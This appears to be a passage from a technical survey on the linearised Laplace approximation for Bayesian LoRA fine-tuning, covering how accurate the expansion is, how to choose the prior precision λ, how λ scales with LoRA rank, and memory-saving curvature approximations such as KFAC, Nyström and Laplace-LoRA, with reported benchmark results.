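Experiments by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues confirm that the logit variance of linearised predictions follows the formula for the kept terms. At a fixed α, this variance is proportional to 1/(rλ), provided the size of the trained weights does not change with the rank r. Across 30 runs with ranks from 4 to 64, the product of r, λ and the average logit variance showed no trend with rank. Including the dropped term would add a part proportional to 1/(rλ²), so the best λ would change with rank in a different way. They did not test predictions that include this term.

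### A test on a small network

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also measured the error of a Taylor approximation directly. They applied random LoRA updates to the first layer of a tanh classifier with 20 inputs and 12 hidden units. The entries of such an update are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is r/λ² if α/r is 1. To leading order, the output variance is therefore this entry variance times the squared length of the gradient, and the mean shift is half the entry variance times the trace of the second-derivative matrix. They compared both formulas with the full network's outputs at six inputs, using 40,000 random updates for each combination of rank and prior strength.

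| Prior variance of the output | Error of the formulas |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.003, rank 8 or more | under 2% for the variance, at most 17% for the mean shift |
| 0.1 | over 50% |

The formulas overestimated the variance for strong priors, because the network's output saturates and cannot change as much as its linear approximation. The linear variance was too low in the example of 5·tanh(w) with a standard deviation of 1, so the direction of the error depends on the network and the values of its weights. Rank 1 was less accurate than higher ranks, because the product of two Gaussian variables has heavier tails than a sum of many such products.

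If the output is a class probability, as in the paper's analysis of classification, variances of 0.003 and 0.1 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.32. The formulas were therefore accurate when the probability could vary by a few percentage points under the prior, and poor when it could vary across a large part of its range.

These thresholds do not carry over directly to linearised Laplace. The test expands around pretrained weights under the prior, whereas linearised Laplace expands around fine-tuned weights under the posterior. The test also treats the whole update BA as the variable, so it does not include the error from dropping the product δB·δA. If the output is a probability, part of the saturation comes from the softmax or sigmoid, which linearised Laplace does not linearise. Errors should still be small for small output changes and rise steeply after that.

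The linear approximation becomes inaccurate for other properties of the output distribution before it does for the variance. In a separate test on networks with one tanh layer, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimated the LoRA rank from the heaviness of the output's tails. Estimates from the full and linearised networks agreed to within 3 percent at an output variance of 0.0002, but the estimates became less accurate for stronger priors. Probabilities that depend on rare, extreme logits may therefore be less reliable than S(x) alone suggests.

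### Checking one's own model

No published threshold says whether the expansion is accurate for a particular fine-tuned model, but a user can measure it. The check compares the change in the network's logits with the linear prediction for the same draw of the weights, while the Gaussian gets narrower:

1. Draw about 50 weight changes d from the Gaussian with covariance Σ, using the same approximation of Σ as for the predictions.

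2. Choose scales c of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Multiplying d by c multiplies the covariance by c².

3. For each draw, scale and test input, run the full network with weights θ* + cd and record how far its logits move. The linear prediction is cJ(x)d. Software can compute J(x)d in about the time of a few runs of the network, without storing J(x).

4. Divide the size of the difference between the two by the size of the linear prediction. For a classifier, use gaps between logits.

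For 5·tanh(w) with a standard deviation of 1 and a draw one standard deviation up, the relative error is 52 percent at c = 1, 32 percent at 0.5, 17 percent at 0.25 and 7 percent at 0.1. The linear term shrinks in proportion to c and the quadratic term in proportion to c², so halving c should roughly halve the relative error once the quadratic term is the main source of error. The error falls by less than half between c = 1 and c = 0.5, which suggests that higher-order terms also matter at c = 1.

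Running each draw a second time with the opposite sign isolates the mean shift. Averaging the logits at θ* + cd and θ* − cd and subtracting the trained logits cancels the linear part and leaves approximately ½c²dᵀKd. In the example, this gives −0.016 at c = 0.1 and −1.40 at c = 1. If the shift has the same sign for nearly all draws and is large compared with the standard deviation of the logit, many small second derivatives are adding up, as in the example with a million weights.

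The test inputs should include some that differ from the training data, because J(x), K and the error all depend on the input. The library *laplax* by Weber and colleagues supports both sampled and linearised predictions, so a user can also compare their final probabilities.

If the relative error is small at c = 1, S(x) describes the real network's spread under the Gaussian, and sampling weights should give nearly the same predictions. If the error becomes small only at c = 0.1, λ would have to be about a hundred times larger for the expansion to hold in the directions where the prior dominates. That alone is not a reason to raise λ, since linearised predictions can be better than sampled ones even where the expansion fails. When it does fail, S(x) is better treated as a score whose scale needs fitting to held-out data.

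## How wide should the weight Gaussian be?

The prior precision λ largely sets the size of the error bars. Along an eigenvector of the GGN with eigenvalue h, the weight Gaussian has variance 1/(h + λ), where h is the curvature contributed by the training data. If h is 10,000, lowering λ from 100 to 1 raises the variance by about 1 percent. If h is zero, the same change raises the variance from 0.01 to 1. A small fine-tuning set leaves nearly all directions of the LoRA weights unconstrained, as noted earlier, so λ alone sets the variance in them.

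Kuśmierczyk and colleagues compared two ways of choosing λ for RoBERTa-large. The resulting values were up to 30 times apart for the same fine-tuned model, but the product of λ and the average logit variance agreed to within 10 percent. The logit variance was therefore nearly proportional to 1/λ over that range, so the data had done little to reduce it.

Changing λ can have a large effect on the predicted probabilities. Suppose the logit gap on a two-option question is 2 and its variance is 100/λ. The trained network gives the first option a probability of 0.88. By the probit formula, the averaged probability is also 0.88 at λ = 1,000, but it falls to 0.71 at λ = 10 and to 0.53 at λ = 0.1. A user can therefore get almost any confidence between 0.5 and 0.88 by changing λ, and needs a principled way to choose λ.

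### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior on the weights. Choosing the λ that maximises it requires no held-out data. With the quadratic approximation of the loss, the average is a Gaussian integral, and its logarithm is

log p(y | θ*) − ½λ‖θ*‖² + ½P log λ − ½ log det(GGN + λI)

The first term measures how well the trained network fits the labels and does not depend on λ. The second is the exponent of the prior at the trained weights, and it penalises a large λ because a narrow prior makes weights far from zero improbable. The third comes from the peak density of the prior, which rises as the prior narrows. The fourth is, up to a constant, the log of the volume of the weight Gaussian.

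The last two terms are easier to read together. If the eigenvalues of the GGN are h₁ to h_P, they add up to

−½ [log(1 + h₁/λ) + … + log(1 + h_P/λ)]

This measures how much the data narrow the Gaussian relative to the prior, so a direction with h = 0 contributes nothing. Antorán Cabiscol describes this quantity as the information gained from the data, up to a constant factor. It penalises a small λ, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many weights that the data rule out.

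Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = γ / ‖θ*‖², where γ = h₁/(h₁ + λ) + … + h_P/(h_P + λ)

Each term of γ is close to 1 if the data determine the weights in its direction and close to 0 if the prior does. Antorán Cabiscol calls γ the effective dimension, since it counts the directions that the data determine. The best λ is γ divided by the squared length of the trained weights. In the earlier example with one logit and two weights, the data contribute a curvature of 1 in the first direction and none in the second. If the trained weights are (1, 0), the best λ is 0.62.

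In practice, software maximises the marginal likelihood by taking gradient steps on λ or its logarithm. Yang and colleagues took 100 such steps for Laplace-LoRA. Antorán Cabiscol warns that the approach can overfit if the dataset is small or there are many precisions to choose.

Large networks cause another problem, because γ excludes the flat directions but ‖θ*‖² includes the weights' length along them. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* reports that maximising the marginal likelihood over all weights made the prior far too wide. It instead applies the formula only within the few high-curvature directions that its Gaussian covers, using the trained weights' length along those directions.

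The same study's average-loss scaling, described earlier, also widens the Gaussian. In a test on a recurrent network that writes molecules as strings of characters, the trained weights produced 8,692 valid molecules out of 10,000. Weights sampled in three directions from the standard Gaussian produced 8,732, but those sampled from the wider Gaussian produced 4,435. The model was already reasonably calibrated, so widening the Gaussian could do little to improve its calibration.

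### When the trained weights are not an optimum

The formula for the marginal likelihood holds for a given λ only if θ* minimises the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty for that λ. David MacKay's 1992 procedure met this condition by retraining the network after each change of λ. Retraining a large modern network several times takes too much compute, so most users change λ once and keep the weights fixed.

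Antorán and colleagues identify three common practices that violate the condition even before λ changes. Stochastic training does not settle exactly at a minimum. Early stopping ends training when a validation score is best, which is usually before the loss is lowest. Normalisation layers leave the loss with no minimum. Longer training did not help in their experiments, where the error bars from the textbook formula moved further from those of a corrected version as training went on.

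The two-weight example shows how the error arises. Suppose the second weight is randomly initialised to 2. The data don't constrain it, so training stops at (1, 2). The squared length of the weights is then 5 instead of 1, and the formula gives λ = 0.17 instead of 0.62. The variance in the unconstrained direction rises from 1.6 to 5.9 solely because of that initial value.

Laplace-LoRA is open to the same error. Yang and colleagues call the fine-tuned weights a MAP estimate, but they fine-tuned with weight decay set to 0, so training maximised the likelihood alone. This corresponds to λ = 0, an infinitely wide prior. Any positive λ chosen afterwards adds a penalty whose gradient at the trained weights is λθ*. Keeping this gradient would move the centre of the Gaussian to zero in a flat direction.

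Laplace-LoRA drops the gradient and leaves the centre at θ*, but the marginal likelihood still contains ‖θ*‖², including the part in flat directions. LoRA training initialises B to zero and A to random values, so some of that norm is left over from initialisation, as in the example.

### Two repairs

Antorán and colleagues' first repair chooses λ with the linearised network, whose loss has a minimum even where the original network's has none:

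1. Train the network as usual. Compute the Jacobians and the GGN at the trained weights θ*, and keep them fixed from then on.

2. For the current λ, find the weights θ_lin that minimise the linearised network's training loss plus ½λ‖θ_lin‖².

3. Put θ_lin in place of θ* in the term −½λ‖θ*‖², and choose the λ that maximises the marginal likelihood.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until θ_lin and λ stop changing.

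5. Predict with the trained network's logits as the mean, and use the final λ in the covariance.

The weights θ_lin are used only to choose λ, so the network's own logits do not change. Strictly, the GGN should be recomputed at each new θ_lin, but Antorán and colleagues found that this made little difference. In the two-weight example, the second weight does not affect the linearised network's fit to the data, so the penalty moves it from 2 to zero. The procedure converges to θ_lin = (1.57, 0) and λ = 0.31, giving a variance of 3.2 instead of 5.9 in the unconstrained direction.

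Their second repair deals with normalisation layers. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by any positive number k leaves the network's output unchanged. The k that training settles on depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay. If the whole network shares a single λ, the error bars depend on k even though the predictions do not.

Giving each group of normalised weights, usually each layer, its own λ fixes this. If k doubles, the Jacobian for those weights halves, and the λ that maximises the marginal likelihood for that group falls to a quarter of its old value. In flat directions, the group adds a variance to each logit equal to the squared Jacobian divided by λ, so the two changes cancel. A single shared λ cannot fall for one group without also falling for the others.

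Antorán and colleagues tested both repairs with the mean predictions held fixed, so that only the variances could change the NLL. On handwritten digits, a small residual network with one λ had a test NLL of 0.252 with the textbook formula and 0.017 with the first repair. A transformer's NLL fell from 0.310 to 0.162. On CIFAR-10, the NLL of a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and KFAC curvature fell from 0.570 to 0.190, and to 0.112 with a simplified linear model that drops the constant term. Separate precisions helped most in an image-reconstruction network. They had modest effects on classifiers with normalisation layers and made one small network without such layers worse.

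The first repair applies directly to LoRA. The argument for the second does not, because the frozen matrix W₀ stays the same size when BA grows, so normalisation no longer cancels the change. But LoRA has the other symmetry described earlier, in which doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged. By the same reasoning, separate precisions for A and B would remove the dependence on how training split the scale between them.

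### Searching on held-out data

The more direct way to choose λ is to try values and keep the one with the lowest NLL on held-out examples. This takes little compute because the trained weights, the Jacobians and the GGN do not depend on λ. Yang and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the training data and stored its logits and Jacobians. They then took 1,000 gradient steps on λ, each time sampling logits for four held-out questions and adjusting λ to make the correct answers more probable.

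This method does not need θ* to be an optimum. It can also compensate for errors in the linear expansion or the curvature, because it scores the final probabilities. The resulting λ is better understood as a fitted scale than as a belief about the weights. The main drawback is having less training data, which slightly reduced accuracy in the Laplace-LoRA experiments.

The method for tuning λ mattered a great deal when Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation only to the LoRA weights of the output layer. On the medium-sized version of Winogrande, tuning λ by marginal likelihood lowered the NLL from 1.51 to 1.45, while tuning it on held-out data lowered the NLL from 2.43 to 0.56. The starting values differ because the two experiments used different amounts of training data and different stopping points, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap in improvement.

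### An estimate made before fine-tuning

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues proposed a third way in October 2026, which needs only the pretrained model and the training examples. The pretrained model must already give probabilities for the task, which RoBERTa does by filling in a blank after a review with a positive or negative word.

This method estimates the prior's width from the pretrained model's errors. For a two-class question, let the residual r_n be the label (0 or 1) minus the pretrained probability of class 1. The Bayesian model assumes that a single LoRA update, drawn from the prior, generated all the labels. If two inputs respond to weight updates in the same way, this update should push both probabilities in the same direction, so their residuals should tend to have the same sign. The strength of this tendency indicates how large the update was.

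To leading order, for two different examples n and m,

average of r_n r_m ≈ q × (g_n · g_m)

Here g_n is the gradient of the probability with respect to the adapted weight matrices, and q is the prior variance of each entry of the LoRA update. The random noise in the labels is independent across examples, so it averages out of the product. A least-squares fit over all pairs gives

q = Σ r_n r_m (g_n · g_m) / Σ (g_n · g_m)²

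and λ = α/√(qr), where r without a subscript is the LoRA rank and α is LoRA's scaling constant. As an illustration, residuals of 0.4 and 0.3 and a gradient product of 6,000 give q = 0.00002. With α = 8 and rank 8, λ is about 630. If q comes out at zero or below, the method sets λ to its maximum, which amounts to no correction.

Comparing the average label with the average pretrained probability would be simpler, but it fails. The prior shifts the average probability only through second derivatives, which change sign at a probability of one half. In a balanced simulated task, the positive and negative shifts cancelled almost completely, leaving 0.3 percent of the signal.

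The pairwise method needs one forward and one backward pass over the training set and uses random projections to compress the gradients. It took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for the fine-tuning. In simulations with a known prior, it recovered the prior standard deviation to within 6 percent on average for classification. The simulated tasks had 400,000 examples each, far more than a typical fine-tuning set, so estimates on real tasks may be much noisier. The formula also becomes biased when the prior allows large changes in the output, as the small-network test in the previous section showed.

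### The three methods on RoBERTa-large

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues compared the methods on three sentiment datasets (SST-2 and MR, both of film reviews, and CR, of customer reviews) and on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. The datasets had between 64 and 4,096 examples, of which 20 percent were held out. Every method used the same fine-tuned model and the same KFAC curvature, so only λ differed. The fine-tuning again used no weight decay. With 1,024 examples, the average test NLL over three runs was:

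| Method | AG News | CR | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.746 | 0.448 | 0.461 | 0.384 |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0.747 | 0.574 | 0.807 | 0.479 |
| Marginal likelihood | 1.034 | 0.475 | 0.514 | 0.412 |
| Estimate before fine-tuning | 0.395 | 0.218 | 0.331 | 0.231 |
| Held-out search | 0.307 | 0.190 | 0.263 | 0.167 |
| Estimate plus temperature | 0.307 | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.165 |
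| Fine-tuned model plus temperature | 0.314 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.176 |

The new estimate had a lower NLL than the fine-tuned model alone in all 46 runs. It also beat the marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, but at 4,096 examples the marginal likelihood was better on two of the sentiment tasks. Held-out search lowered the NLL by a further 0.03 to 0.09 on average compared with the new estimate.

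Fitting a temperature to the estimate's predictions on the held-out examples closed most of that gap, leaving at most 0.01 with 256 or more examples. With 64 examples, only 13 were held out, and a temperature made the NLL worse. But a user with enough held-out data to fit a temperature could also use temperature scaling on the fine-tuned model without a Gaussian, and at 1,024 examples this came within about 0.01 of held-out search on every task. The estimate is therefore most useful when there is no held-out data to spare.

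Maximising the marginal likelihood worked badly because it gave a λ orders of magnitude too small, which made the predictions underconfident. On AG News with 1,024 examples, its ECE was 0.474, compared with 0.084 for the fine-tuned model alone. Averaging can also change accuracy when there are more than two classes, and here accuracy fell from 90 to 84 percent with 1,024 examples and from 86 to 40 percent with 64.

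The formula λ = γ/‖θ*‖² suggests why. Of the 1,024 examples, 819 remain for training, and with two classes each constrains at most one direction in weight space, so γ is at most 819. If the squared length of the LoRA weights were 100, λ could be at most about 8, whereas the best values on CR ranged from 63 to 631, depending on the LoRA rank. KFAC changes γ somewhat, but a large weight vector and confident training predictions would both push λ down.

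A further experiment supports this explanation. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fine-tuned again with a weight-decay penalty that matched their estimated λ, so that the trained weights were close to a true MAP estimate. Selecting λ by marginal likelihood then gave values near their estimate and matched its NLL and calibration. The fine-tuned model was also much less overconfident to begin with, so the choice of λ mattered less for every method. With the smallest training sets, the penalty reduced accuracy by holding the weights close to their pretrained values.

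The marginal likelihood can still work without weight decay. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned without it, and on Llama2-7B the marginal likelihood gave large improvements when the Gaussian covered all LoRA weights. Neither paper explains why the results differ.

### How λ should change with the LoRA rank

Since q is a property of the task, one estimate of it should work for every LoRA rank. The prior variance of each entry of the update is α²/(rλ²). To keep this variance fixed as r grows, λ must fall as 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank should halve λ.

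Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this with 1,024 examples and ranks from 4 to 64, comparing the estimate with the λ that had the lowest held-out NLL. On AG News, they found:

| Rank | Best λ | Estimated λ | Test NLL at best λ | Test NLL at estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,512 | 3,340 | 0.308 | 0.367 |
| 16 | 631 | 1,670 | 0.301 | 0.411 |
| 64 | 158 | 835 | 0.300 | 0.486 |

As the rank r rose from 4 to 64, the estimate fell by a factor of 4, as the theory requires, but the best λ fell by a factor of 16. On both tasks tested, AG News and CR, the best λ was almost exactly proportional to 1/r.

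The mismatch comes from linearised prediction. An update drawn from the prior is the product of two random matrices, so its variance depends on 1/λ². The linearised network drops that product, and its variance is proportional to 1/(rλ), as explained in the previous section. To keep this variance at the level that predicts best, λ must fall as 1/r.

The estimate is therefore a reasonable guess at the prior but an increasingly poor setting for the linearised predictive as the rank grows. Fitting a temperature on held-out data removed the loss at every rank. In theory, the best λ for the sampled predictive, which keeps the product, would fall at a rate between 1/r and 1/√r.

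If a λ of 400 works well at rank 8, the 1/r rule gives a starting point of about 200 at rank 16. This rule holds only for the usual LoRA scaling of α/r. Some implementations scale by α/√r instead, which cancels the linearised variance's dependence on rank, so the best λ should stay roughly the same across ranks.

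## How is it computed for millions or billions of weights?

In the formula S(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, Σ has P² entries and the Jacobian J(x) has C × P. For the six million LoRA weights of a fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Σ would take up 144 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, and computing it by matrix inversion would take around 10²⁰ operations. The Jacobian is much smaller, with 24 million entries (about 100 megabytes) for a question with four options, but it has to be recomputed for every new input.

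Every practical version of the method therefore replaces Σ with something smaller. Some replacements make S(x) too large and others make it too small.

### Ignoring correlations between weights

The simplest replacement keeps only the diagonal of the GGN, one number per weight, and discards all correlations between weights. Suppose a network has one logit, two weights and λ = 1, and its single training example has Jacobian (2, 2) and p = 0.5. The exact precision matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the diagonal version drops the two off-diagonal ones. The logit variances for two test inputs are:

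| Jacobian of the test input | Exact | Diagonal | First weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.67 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The training example constrains only the sum of the two weights, but the diagonal version constrains each weight separately. Its variance is therefore too large at the training input and too small at an input where the output depends on the difference between the weights. The error grows with the number of weights. With a thousand weights instead of two, all with Jacobian entries of 2, the exact variance at the training input is 4.0 and the diagonal version gives 2,000. Yang and colleagues found that the diagonal version did not consistently improve ECE or NLL when applied to LoRA weights.

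KFAC keeps some of the correlations between weights in the same layer. If a linear layer has input a, and g is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to its weight matrix is gaᵀ. The layer's block of the GGN is then the sum over training examples of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), with ggᵀ averaged over the labels the model might predict. The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the right matrix. KFAC approximates this sum by a single Kronecker product, between the sum of the aaᵀ matrices and the average of the ggᵀ matrices.

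For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has 281 trillion entries. The two KFAC factors have 16.8 million each.

KFAC is exact within a layer if there is only one training example, or if the sizes of a and g are unrelated across examples. Otherwise it can underestimate or overestimate the curvature. Take a layer with a single weight and two training examples. If a and g are both 2 on one example and both 0 on the other, the curvature is 16 and KFAC gives 8. If a is 2 and g is 0 on one example, and a is 0 and g is 2 on the other, the curvature is 0 and KFAC still gives 8.

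KFAC also discards every correlation between layers, which has the effect shown in the table when the two weights are in different layers. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022) found that KFAC came close to the exact error bars on a regression with 16 data points, which is small enough for the exact calculation.

### Covering fewer weights

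Another way to shrink Σ is to treat most weights as fixed at their trained values. Last-layer Laplace does this for everything before the final linear layer. The Jacobian for that layer's weights consists of copies of the layer's input, so S(x) needs one forward pass and no backward pass. The linear expansion is also exact, as explained earlier. This exactness does not fully carry over to LoRA, because the adapter on the output layer is a product BA.

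Fixing weights can only reduce the variance. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that any subset of the weights gives a lower average variance than the full set, and that adding weights to a subset never widens the gap. For a single input, if j is the gradient of one logit, the logit's variance jᵀΣj is the largest value that 2jᵀv − vᵀΣ⁻¹v can take over all vectors v. Fixing a weight forces its entry in v to be zero, and a maximum over fewer vectors cannot be larger. In the table above, fixing every weight except the first gives a variance of 2 for both inputs instead of 2.67 and 8.

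Lowering λ raises the variance again, so tuning λ can correct the overall scale but not restore differences between inputs that depend on the fixed weights, such as 2.67 versus 8 in the example.

Raha and colleagues propose two ways to choose the subset. One, Gradient-Laplace, keeps the k weights with the largest average squared gradient over a reference dataset. An earlier rule kept the weights with the smallest curvature, because their variance is largest. But a weight's contribution to the logit's variance is its own variance times its squared gradient. If N examples all have gradient j for one weight and loss curvature H with respect to the logit, that weight adds j²/(NHj² + λ) to the logit's variance, and this amount increases with j².

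Greedy-Laplace starts with 2k weights chosen this way, then repeatedly picks the weight with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix and updates the rest of the matrix to account for that choice. This accounts for correlations, but the computation grows with k³. Raha and colleagues prove that Gradient-Laplace's subset beats other subsets in some high-dimensional settings. Their main analysis is for regression, with an extension to classification.

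### Using the kernel instead of the weights

An exact calculation is conceivable for very small fine-tuning sets using the Gaussian process form from earlier, whose matrix has a row for each combination of training example and class. For the 640 two-option training questions in the small version of Winogrande, the Jacobians have 7.7 billion entries, which take up about 31 gigabytes.

For 50,000 images in ten classes, the matrix has 500,000 rows. As noted earlier, using only a subset of the images leaves the variance too high. Immer and colleagues also treated the classes as independent. Deng and colleagues point out that these shortcuts are heuristic, and use the Nyström method instead. It finds a small number K of weight directions that explain most of the kernel:

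1. Pick M random pairs of a training input and a class, and compute the gradient of that class's logit for each.

2. Compute the M by M matrix of inner products between these gradients, and keep its K largest eigenvalues with their eigenvectors.

3. Combine the gradients using each eigenvector as coefficients, and rescale the result to unit length. This gives K weight directions v₁ to v_K.

4. Represent each input by the C by K matrix φ(x) = [J(x)v₁, …, J(x)v_K].

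5. Pass once through the training data to compute G = φ(x₁)ᵀH₁φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_N)ᵀH_Nφ(x_N) + λI, and predict with S(x) ≈ φ(x) G⁻¹ φ(x)ᵀ.

G is only K by K. Forward-mode differentiation computes each product J(x)v in a single run of the network without forming J(x), so a prediction takes K runs. Deng and colleagues used M = 2,000 and K = 20. For six million LoRA weights, 20 directions would take up about half a gigabyte.

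This method discards all variance outside the K directions, so S(x) is too small at a given λ, for the same reason as with subsets of weights. Deng and colleagues derive an error bound that falls as M grows but never goes below 1/λ, the prior variance of a discarded direction.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, the results over five runs were:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
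|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 94.4% | 0.252 | 0.037 |
| Diagonal, all weights | 92.9% | 0.843 | 0.480 |
| KFAC, all weights | 89.8% | 1.174 | 0.579 |
| Last layer | 94.4% | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| Nyström, 20 directions | 94.4% | 0.187 | 0.007 |

An ECE of 0.480 at 92.9 percent accuracy means the diagonal version was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 45 percent. Inflated variances like those in the two-weight example would produce this, but so would a λ that is too small. Deng and colleagues tuned λ for the competing methods and could not explain why the diagonal and KFAC versions failed. Yang and colleagues got good results with KFAC on LoRA weights, so it does not always fail.

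The Nyström version's test NLL first fell and then rose as more training examples went into G, because the variance in the retained directions kept shrinking. Last-layer Laplace had the same problem, and tuning λ only partly fixed it. Deng and colleagues recommend checking held-out NLL while accumulating G and stopping when it starts to rise.

On ImageNet, the standard Laplace software ran out of memory or took too long, while the Nyström version worked. For a vision transformer, the Nyström version lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.039 to 0.022, but negative log-likelihood (NLL) only from 0.700 to 0.695.

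### Drawing weights by solving optimisation problems

It is also possible to draw weights from the Gaussian without ever computing Σ. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models with application to linearised Laplace*, do this by adding random noise to a least-squares problem:

1. Draw a weight vector θ₀ from the prior, and for each training example a noise vector ε_n with covariance H_n⁻¹.

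2. Find the vector z that minimises the sum over examples of ½(J(x_n)z − ε_n)ᵀH_n(J(x_n)z − ε_n), plus ½λ‖z − θ₀‖².

The minimiser is

z = Σ (λθ₀ + J(x₁)ᵀH₁ε₁ + … + J(x_N)ᵀH_Nε_N)

The vector in brackets has covariance λI plus the GGN, which is Σ⁻¹. The covariance of z is therefore ΣΣ⁻¹Σ = Σ, so z is an exact draw of θ − θ*. (Softmax has no H⁻¹, but only the products H_nε_n enter the solution, and software can draw those directly with covariance H_n.)

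Fitting random noise makes gradients from small batches of data very noisy, so Antorán, Padhy and colleagues move the noise from the data term to the penalty. This changes the loss only by a constant.

For a new input, each draw z gives one set of logits, f(x, θ*) + J(x)z, which takes one Jacobian-vector product to compute. Unlike the draws in the sampled predictive, these pass through the linearised network. The same draws also give λ = γ/‖θ*‖², because the effective dimension γ is the average of zᵀ(GGN)z.

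This method discards no correlations. Its errors come from stopping the optimisation early and from using a limited number of draws. Most of the computation goes into solving one large optimisation problem per draw, which is done only once, before prediction. The largest tests covered ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, and an image-reconstruction network with 251,000 outputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) use a related method that builds an ensemble by running gradient descent on linearised networks.

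### Training a second network to imitate the kernel

Another option is to learn the kernel. *NeuralEF* (2022) trained neural networks to approximate a kernel matrix with 500,000 rows in half a day. Ortega, Rodríguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel*, train a surrogate network g so that g(x)g(x')ᵀ ≈ J(x)J(x')ᵀ. At each training step they draw a random vector v with entries of 1 and −1 and use J(x)v (J(x')v)ᵀ as the target. The average of this target over v is exactly J(x)J(x')ᵀ. The target from a single v is very noisy, so the surrogate has to average over many steps. For a variance that many weights contribute to, the target's standard deviation is about 1.4 times the true value.

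After training, the surrogate replaces the Jacobian, so predictions need no differentiation. However, it is not guaranteed to be accurate on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ortega and colleagues therefore add training inputs from another dataset, but a user may not know which ones to choose.

The method was tested on a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.253, compared with 0.254 for the trained network alone and 0.271 for last-layer Laplace. Its expected calibration error was 0.008, compared with 0.010 and 0.023. The gain over the trained network is too small to show much, and the experiment does not test the method at the scale it is meant for.

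### The Laplace-LoRA algorithm

Yang and colleagues combine two of these economies. They cover only the LoRA weights, and use KFAC for their curvature. The curvature they compute is the Fisher information, which equals the GGN for softmax:

F = E[∇log p(y | x₁, θ*) ∇log p(y | x₁, θ*)ᵀ] + … + E[∇log p(y | x_N, θ*) ∇log p(y | x_N, θ*)ᵀ]

Each average is over labels y drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. The equation in their paper omits the logarithm, although their KFAC formula includes it. For one logit with p = 0.99, the correct curvature is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, but omitting the logarithm gives the square of that, about 0.0001. Another easy mistake is to use the training label instead of averaging over labels. If the label is 1, this gives (1 − p)² = 0.0001.

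The algorithm treats A and B as two separate linear layers. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix, A has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, and B has 8 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Each layer therefore has one 8 by 8 KFAC factor and one 4,096 by 4,096 factor, which is as large as the frozen matrix. Llama2-7B has 64 such query and value matrices, so the 128 large factors would contain about 2.1 billion numbers in total.

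To avoid storing them, Yang and colleagues approximate each large factor as UUᵀ, where U has 4,096 rows and only a few columns, for example 10. They build U one vector at a time:

1. Start with U = 0.

2. Append the next vector, which is a layer input for A and an output gradient for B, as an extra column of U.

3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the widened matrix. Keep the 10 largest singular values, and set U to the corresponding left singular vectors multiplied by them.

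4. Repeat until the training data run out.

The method never stores the large factor in memory, and the U matrices for all the attention layers together hold about 5 million numbers. Each truncation discards some curvature, which can only make UUᵀ smaller than the full factor and the variance larger than with ordinary KFAC. Unlike the Nyström method, this low-rank approximation simplifies the curvature before adding λI, so directions outside U keep their prior variance of 1/λ instead of losing it.

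For prediction, write the small factor as LLᵀ, and let G_i be the gradient of logit i with respect to one layer's weights, arranged as a 4,096 by 8 matrix. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a low-rank matrix plus a multiple of the identity, gives that layer's contribution to S:

S_ij = (1/λ) vec(G_i)ᵀvec(G_j) − (1/λ²) vec(UᵀG_iL)ᵀ M⁻¹ vec(UᵀG_jL)

M = I + (1/λ)(LᵀL ⊗ UᵀU)

Here vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector. The first term is the variance under the prior, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. Summing the contributions of all layers gives S(x). With 10 columns in U and LoRA rank 8, M is 80 by 80. The determinant in the marginal likelihood also reduces to the determinant of M, so trying a new λ takes little computation.

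LoRA's output depends on the product of A and B, which makes them correlated. Treating A and B as separate layers ignores this correlation. In the earlier toy network f = θ₁θ₂ with trained weights (2, 2), treating the two weights as separate layers raises the logit variance from its exact value of 5.0 to 9.0. It also shrinks the Gaussian's variance in the direction (1, −1) from 5.6 to 1.1.

### Memory for fitting and for prediction

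Yang and colleagues report that the method adds very little memory use or running time. They computed the Kronecker factors ten times during a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps. Peak memory rose by 1 to 5 percent, for example from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes on the small Winogrande dataset, and running time rose by 2 to 14 percent. A user needs to compute the factors only once, which would add about 1 percent to the running time.

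Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, reached a very different conclusion with the original Laplace-LoRA code. They measured memory during prediction on batches of four Winogrande questions, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than every other method, and the amount grew quickly with model size. It was also slower than a single fine-tuned model, although it avoids the ten runs per input that sampling methods need.

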